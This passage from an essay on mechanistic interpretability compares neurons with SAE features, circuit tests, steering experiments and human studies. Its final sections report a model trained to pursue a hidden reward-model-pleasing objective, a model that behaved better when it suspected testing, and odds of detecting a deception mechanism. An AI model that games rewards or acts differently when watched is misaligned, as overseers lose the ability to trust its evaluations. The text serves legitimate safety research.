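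The same paper provides part of a good reply to this. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, while in random models they mostly stayed tied to one or a few. Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control by shuffling the weights of their one-layer transformer. The SAE's features then included many for single tokens and others the researchers couldn't interpret. In that small model, description scores did distinguish trained weights from random ones, and Heap and colleagues also found a wider gap in their smaller models.

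So trained models do have features that random ones lack, but a high average score isn't evidence of them. Tests of how a feature affects the output, such as the one on the Arabic feature, are more convincing.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues, at Transluce and Stanford, compared neurons with SAE features by asking how many of each it takes to reproduce a behaviour. The behaviour was subject-verb agreement, as in the choice between "has" and "have". The score m is the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit, they replaced the activations of everything outside it with average values:

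faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m_full is the score of the undisturbed model, m_circuit is the score with only the circuit left intact, and m_none is the score with all the candidate units replaced. If these are 4, 3.8 and 0.5, the faithfulness is 3.3/3.5, or 0.94. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula, but m_circuit is replaced by the score with the circuit replaced and everything else left intact. If that score is 0.6, the completeness is 0.1/3.5, or 0.03. (This measure is unrelated to the completeness of attribution methods.) A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, meaning that it is enough to produce the behaviour, and a completeness of 0, meaning that nothing outside it can produce the behaviour.

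For each kind of sentence, Arora and colleagues ranked the units on 300 pairs of examples and tested circuits of different sizes on 40 new pairs. They used Llama 3.1 8B and publicly available SAEs with eight times as many units as there are dimensions in the vectors the SAEs rebuild.

Earlier studies found that circuits of neurons were much larger than circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to the studies' choice to measure the coordinates of the MLP layer's output. The output weights make each coordinate a sum over all 14,336 neurons in the layer, so one neuron's effect is spread over thousands of coordinates. Measuring the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, as expected if the neurons form a privileged basis and the output coordinates don't.

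The other choice was the attribution method. Integrated gradients still left neurons somewhat behind SAE features. Arora and colleagues replaced it with a method called RelP, which freezes the nonlinear parts of the model at their values for the current input, so that the rest behaves almost like a linear formula. The score of a neuron is then

score = (activation on this sentence − activation on its pair) × gradient in the frozen model

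For example, "The parents" is paired with "The parent". Gated neurons need a correction because they multiply two numbers. In the earlier example, a gate value of 3.40 and a second factor of 1.5 gave an activation of 5.10. Multiplying each factor by its gradient attributes the full 5.10 to each, for a total of 10.20, so RelP halves the gradients. RelP needs one backward pass through the model, while integrated gradients used ten in these experiments.

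With RelP, about 200 neurons, a very small share of Llama's total, were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, and neurons did as well as SAE features. Arora and colleagues ran the final tests on the ordinary, unfrozen model, so the approximation can't have inflated the result. Neurons also came close to SAE features in two Gemma models. Neurons did well again when the researchers ranked the units without paired sentences, which matters because most real behaviours have no neat pairs.

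This is strong evidence that neurons can form small circuits. The test only counts units, so it doesn't show that the neurons are as easy to understand as the features. Subject-verb agreement is also a narrow and very regular behaviour, and better SAEs might produce smaller circuits than these did. A short list of neurons also doesn't explain how they interact. When Arora and colleagues started with 1,000 neurons and removed weak links, they needed about 100,000 links to keep faithfulness above 80%.

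### Steering the steps from Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then repeated Anthropic's capital-city experiment with neurons in a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions. For the question about Dallas, their method selected 257 neurons. The team picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". These groups match those that Anthropic's researchers had found by using transcoders on a different model.

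To test the groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except "state". For instance, when they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capital of another state. This is good evidence that the model represents the state separately from the instruction to name its capital.

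One neuron, whose description mentions the word "is" in statements about state capitals, had a large effect on its own. Arora and colleagues varied its activation from zero to twice its normal value on 50 questions about different cities. In most cases, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". Huang and colleagues never changed an answer in the expected way with one neuron in GPT-2 XL, but they chose neurons by their descriptions, whereas this one had the highest attribution score in its group.

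The explanation has gaps. The researchers chose the 23 neurons, fewer than a tenth of those selected, because their descriptions made sense. They had also excluded 12 neurons that were active on every dataset. Some labels are imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". The researchers picked a suitable multiplier for each group and did not compare the neurons with random ones in the main experiment. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that they need better ways to group and describe neurons.

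Neurons have a practical advantage because using them requires no separately trained network and introduces no error terms. If transcoders and neurons give similar explanations, researchers have little reason to use transcoders unless the transcoder explanations are much shorter. The Dallas experiment didn't test whether they are.

### Training models to be easier to read

Developers could train a model whose own units are easier to understand, instead of extracting better units from a finished model. Bricken and colleagues first tried this by limiting how many neurons could be active at once. The most extreme version allowed only one active neuron, which rules out superposition, but the neurons still responded to several things.

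Bricken and colleagues conclude that limiting activity can't give language models neurons with only one meaning. They explain the failure with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off. The text contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise has to guess among three tokens. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings.

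In November 2025, OpenAI researchers published work on limiting the connections instead. They trained transformers with mostly zero weights, so each neuron reads from and writes to only a few places. This makes circuits easier to trace because there are far fewer possible paths to check. It doesn't remove the incentive in the example above, since a neuron with few connections could still do better by firing on both A and B. The method also produces a new model, so a circuit found in it may not explain the models people already use.

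Ordinary models may be moving in the same direction for other reasons. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated neurons let a model store more features without more activity, and that mixture-of-experts models enforce sparsity by design. This could plausibly explain their results, but they didn't test it by comparing architectures.

### Curves instead of directions

SAEs rest on the assumption that a concept is a direction and that moving further along it means more of the concept. Some concepts, such as the months of the year, don't fit this description. The months form a loop, with December next to January, and researchers have found such loops in language models. If January is at (1, 0) and July is at (−1, 0), the months between them lie along a circle. The straight line from January to July passes through (0, 0), which isn't a month.

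Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* tests this idea on a small model that predicts the next image of a car in a valley. The model's internal vectors for the car's position form a curve. When the researchers moved the activations along this curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved the activations in a straight line between two positions, the image became garbled, and sometimes the car jumped to an unrelated place.

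Goodfire also describes a curve in a language model that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". An SAE splits the curve into more than twenty features, with labels such as words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation" and descriptions of triangles. These labels don't reveal that the features have rhyme in common.

The car experiment is convincing, but the model is tiny, and a car's position is unusually simple to represent. The rhyme example is a single case from a company's own research post, and an automated system wrote the labels by describing each feature separately. A better description might have included the sound. Goodfire itself calls SAEs valuable and is working on ways to rebuild curves from their features.

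Individual neurons can be meaningful even when they jointly represent a curve. Each of InceptionV1's curve detectors has a clear meaning, but researchers have to look at the whole group to see that orientation forms a circle. A set of neurons could cover the rhyme curve in the same way.

### Whether any list could be complete

Listing a model's features can rule out dangerous mechanisms only if everything the model does consists of operations on features that each have their own meaning. The evidence supports the weaker claim that many concepts, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge, correspond to directions. Finding thousands of such cases doesn't show that the rest of the computation has the same form.

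A longer list of units isn't always a better explanation. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape. A small SAE might find these six. A larger one could have nine units, one for each combination of colour and shape, and use only one unit at a time where the small SAE needs two. The nine labels would all be correct, but they would hide that the model treats colour and shape separately. An SAE with a unit for every token in its training data could give perfect reconstructions but would explain nothing.

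The same problem affects the search for missing features. Claude 3 Sonnet can name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. They infer that the model contains many more features than they extracted. But they note that a model could represent New York City by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state", so when a concept seems to have no feature of its own, a larger SAE might not find one either.

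Some units may also have no meaning outside the computation they belong to. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a count of the repetitions, which is essential to the program but isn't a property of its input or output. If a language model had a unit like this, the examples that activate the unit most might look random, and a researcher could understand it only by working out the procedure that uses it.

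A unit with a recognisable meaning can have a different role in a particular circuit. One of the most important neurons in Arora and colleagues' agreement circuit had a machine-written description about the word "podem", Portuguese for "they can". The researchers read its examples and found that its negative side responds to plural subjects in English. Searching the descriptions for grammatical number would have missed this neuron.

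Finally, a model may have knowledge that none of its units represents. A chess program can move its knights correctly because of how all its parts work together, even if none of them stands for the rule about knights. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit. If a model's tendency to deceive were tacit, it wouldn't appear on a list of features, however long. Researchers would have to find it in the connections or in the model's behaviour.

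These arguments show that a list could be incomplete, but they don't establish how much real lists leave out. They apply to neurons as well as to SAE features. However, the neurons' outputs plus a constant vector add up exactly to what the MLP layers contribute to the residual stream, so a list of all the neurons can't omit any of that contribution. It can still omit the attention layers and an explanation of how the neurons work together.

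## Whether people can use what is found inside a model

Researchers can test whether findings about a model's internals are useful by showing them to people, who then try to predict the model's behaviour or learn from it. Researchers can also use the findings in a practical task, such as detecting harmful requests, and compare the results with those of a simpler method.

### Predicting which image activates a unit

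Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether people could predict which of two new images activated a unit more strongly. Participants saw the new images between a group of nine that activated the unit strongly and a group of nine that activated it weakly. If all the strongly activating images contained spirals, for instance, a participant would probably pick the new image with a spiral.

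More than 1,900 people took part online, and the units came from nine image models. When the examples were photographs, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, 80% would mean that they knew it in 60% of cases and guessed correctly in another 20%. They did worse for every model when the examples were synthetic images, like those Cammarata and colleagues generated for the curve detectors.

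However, the new images in this test were the most extreme in the collection. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for two models with slightly less extreme images, which still activated the unit more than about 99% of the collection did. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it was close to chance. The units that people understood best in the easy test weren't reliably the ones they understood best in the harder tests.

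The harder test would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at its strongest activations and to something else at slightly weaker ones. The researchers found no separate peak at the top of the activation range, which makes a sharp switch less likely. But what a unit responds to can still change as its activation gradually declines, as with Cammarata's neuron that fires strongly on the *Titanic* and more weakly on steam engines.

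Larger models were no easier to understand, even though they have more units and therefore less need for superposition. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some had learned from one million images and others from 400 million. None of the newer models did better than the smallest, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and the most recent designs did slightly worse. Most of the differences between models weren't statistically significant, so the lack of improvement is better established than the decline. Units that fired rarely weren't easier to understand either.

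These results don't necessarily contradict Cammarata's report that almost every neuron in the last layer of his retrained InceptionV1 was easy to interpret. He is an expert who can spend hours on a neuron and run further tests, while the participants had 18 pictures per unit. A unit can have a clear function that 18 pictures don't convey. The experiment also covered only image models, all tiny by current standards, so it doesn't show how well people would interpret the neurons of a language model.

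### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

People can sometimes learn from a model's internal activity without a description of it. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses but people don't, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

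AlphaZero examines many possible continuations of the game before it moves. Schut and colleagues compared its activations along the continuation it preferred with those along worse ones. They then searched for a direction, using as few units as possible, on which the preferred continuation scored higher at every step. The concepts they found are therefore combinations of units rather than single neurons.

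Fewer than 2% of these directions proved suitable for teaching. To find teachable concepts, the researchers first trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept and tested it on other positions of the same kind, which eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They also required that activations from AlphaZero's games express a concept better than activations from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

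Each grandmaster first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles illustrating the same concepts. The grandmasters received no names or descriptions for the concepts.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead moved the bishop to g5, then retreated it to e3 after Black attacked it by advancing a pawn to h6. The pawn's advance weakens the black king's position, so the detour is useful even though it looks like a waste of time. White can then sacrifice the queen and come out ahead, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

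All four players solved more puzzles after the lesson. Their scores rose from 0 to 5, from 4 to 7, from 3 to 5 and from 6 to 7. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of about as many new ones after it. Their performance improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. The total gain was 11 puzzles, spread over eight improvements, three ties and two declines, so the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. If it is close to 0.32, the gain is still unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure suggests.

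The main text describes no control group, which is a more basic problem. Grandmasters might also have improved after studying AlphaZero's moves in random positions. The researchers did use this control for the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned less from random positions than from positions chosen to illustrate a concept. They acknowledge that the lesson may simply have primed the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves, and they call the study a proof of concept. Answers were also counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's move, so the experiment measured agreement with AlphaZero, not whether the players won more games.

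### Whether machine concepts need new words

The researchers taught by example partly because they had no words for the concepts. They note that describing a new concept in ordinary language makes it resemble ideas people already have, so a truly new one may need a new term.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and treat interpretability as a problem of communication between them. They propose inventing words for human concepts that machines should learn and for machine concepts that people should learn. A good word would be general enough to use in many contexts but specific enough to convey precise information.

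This proposal could help with neurons that have no short description. For example, no English word covers everything Cammarata's neuron responds to: "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself". But people could just as easily invent a word for an arbitrary mixture. A new word is informative only if people who have learned it from examples agree on where it applies in new text, and if the neuron fires there.

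Hewitt and colleagues demonstrate the idea with two new words, one that controls the length of a model's responses and one that makes them more varied. People already understand length and variety, so although the demonstrations show that new words can help control a model, they don't show that people can learn an unfamiliar machine concept from such words. The chess experiment comes closer to showing that people can learn such a concept, but it used no new words.

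### Steering and detection against simple baselines

A method based on a model's internals may work and still be worse than a simpler one. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares such methods using 500 concepts for each of four layers in two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE features.

In the steering test, a model had to follow an ordinary instruction while a method pushed it towards a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

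score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, and an answer with zero on any of the three scores 0. A model that answers a recipe request by talking only about the bridge therefore scores 0.

The detection test measured how well each method recognised passages that contained the concept. Some passages without the concept were deliberately misleading, for example by using a related word in a different sense. AUROC, the measure used, is the chance that a random passage with the concept scores higher than a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

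One of the baselines, difference in means, needs only labelled examples and subtraction:

w = average activations with the concept − average activations without it

To detect the concept, a researcher takes the dot product of w with the activations on a new passage. To steer the model, they add a multiple of w to the activations. The table shows the average results.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
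|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

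For steering, prompting the model to include the concept worked best. For detection, SAE features did poorly when Wu and colleagues relied on the published descriptions. Choosing the feature that best separated labelled examples brought the score close to the leading methods, but this gives up an SAE's main advantage, that it needs no labels. That score was also almost the same as that of a classifier that only counted words. Because a language model had written the test passages, many of the concepts were probably recognisable from their vocabulary, so a high score is weak evidence that a method detects more than word choice.

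A direction that did well at detection or steering didn't necessarily do well at both. The linear probe, for example, was among the best at detection but among the worst at steering. Probes in earlier experiments had likewise found information the model didn't depend on. The direction trained for both tasks did well at both, so the poor steering scores don't rule out using directions inside a model to control it.

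Wu and colleagues concede that poor descriptions explain at least part of the SAE results. The automatic descriptions often name particular tokens and miss broader ideas. If a feature responds to baseball but its description mentions only the word "pitcher", the feature scores lower on the benchmark because its description is too narrow.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this explanation by labelling features differently. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They predicted that a post had a given tag if an SAE feature was active on a high enough share of the post's tokens, and scored the predictions with a version of F1 that corrects for how common each tag is. They then discarded rare tags, as well as features with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

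Gemma-2-9B steered with these features scored about as well on several forums as the LoRA baseline from AxBench, but still below prompting. When outputs were scored only on whether they included the concept, and not on fluency or following the instruction, steering with the features came close to prompting. Skipping the check for whether a feature affected the output made little difference. Labels based only on where a feature was active were therefore often right about what the feature caused, which surprised Jørgensen and Hansen.

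The LoRA baseline was measured on different concepts, so the comparison with it isn't direct. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, which suggests that topics such as baseball are easier to work into an answer. The 50 best matches were chosen from an SAE with about 131,000 features. When Jørgensen and Hansen took 100 random features with their published descriptions, their results were largely consistent with AxBench. The two papers are therefore compatible. A typical SAE feature with its automatic description is a poor tool for steering, but some carefully chosen features work well.

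Even so, Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model. They don't consider it a good way to run a product, but they find it useful for checking feature labels. If amplifying a feature makes the model talk about baseball, the label "baseball" is unlikely to be an accident of the text in which the researchers found the feature. Prompting can't provide this check because it doesn't target a particular feature.

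The judge adds some uncertainty to both sets of results. Jørgensen and Hansen found that it gave a concept score of zero to several answers that matched the concept. All of these tests used SAE features and other directions in the residual stream, so they don't show how well single MLP neurons would do.

### Harmful requests, hidden objectives and release decisions

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion about SAEs in March 2025, using a task closer to a real safety problem. The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training examples. Ordinary linear probes on the model's activations did very well. Probes restricted to a few SAE features did worse, particularly on the unfamiliar requests, and the team gave SAE research a lower priority as a result.

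This counts against using SAEs when researchers already know what they want to detect and have labelled examples of it. The best-performing method also read the model's activations, so the result doesn't count against looking inside models. SAEs should be more useful when nobody knows what to look for.

Anthropic ran an exercise of that kind, also published in March 2025. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of doing whatever it believed reward models prefer, even when users wouldn't want it. (A reward model is a system that scores a language model's answers during training.) Four teams who didn't know the objective then had to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not.

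The result shows that deeper access helped, but not how much of the help came from the internals. The successful teams could also search the training data, which contained documents about the preferences the model had learned to exploit. Separating the two effects would require giving some teams only the internals and others only the data. The teams also knew there was something to find, which a developer examining a new model rarely knows.

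Developers have also begun to use internal analysis to assess models before release. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model often wrote that a scenario looked like a test, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. So the researchers found directions in the model's activations that represented fake or suspicious situations and suppressed them by steering. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests.

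This finding would have been hard to get from ordinary tests, because asking a model to ignore its suspicions draws attention to them. It suggests that ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat safer than it was. But to attribute the change to the model's awareness of being tested, researchers must compare it with the effect of equally strong steering in random directions.

### Predicting behaviour, changing it and ruling something out

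These experiments tested whether findings about a model's internals help people predict or change what it does. Neither task requires understanding the whole model. A probe for harmful requests can be useful even if nobody understands any other direction in the layer, because researchers can run it on labelled requests and count its mistakes. Similarly, they can judge whether steering worked by reading the model's output.

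For the same reason, researchers can select the findings that work and ignore the rest. A single useful concept is valuable no matter how many others remain unexplained. Schut and colleagues discarded more than 98% of their candidate concepts without harming the lesson.

Ruling something out also depends on the parts of the model that nobody has explained. Suppose there is a probability p that a model contains a mechanism for deception, and a probability c that an analysis would find the mechanism if it existed. If the analysis finds nothing, the probability that the mechanism is there anyway is

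p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + 1 − p]

If p is 10%, the probability that the mechanism is present after a clean result is 5.3% when c is 50%, 1.1% when c is 90% and 0.1% when c is 99%. Partial coverage is therefore somewhat reassuring, but strong assurance requires an analysis that would almost certainly have found the mechanism if it were there.

The value of c can also be much lower than the share of neurons that researchers understand. If researchers must understand all ten of a mechanism's neurons to recognise it, and they understand each neuron with an independent probability of 90%, they will recognise the mechanism only 35% of the time. They would need to understand 99% of neurons to raise this to 90%. Researchers may also understand only a neuron's strongest activations, as the experiments with images suggest, so a neuron they count as understood could still take part in something they would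 miss.

Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. Behavioural tests are also incomplete, since nobody can try every input, so an internal analysis with modest coverage can still be worth running alongside them. If behavioural tests would miss a mechanism 20% of the time and the internal analysis 50% of the time, both would miss it 10% of the time, provided their failures are independent. The failures might not be independent, because a mechanism that stays inactive during testing gives both methods little to observe.
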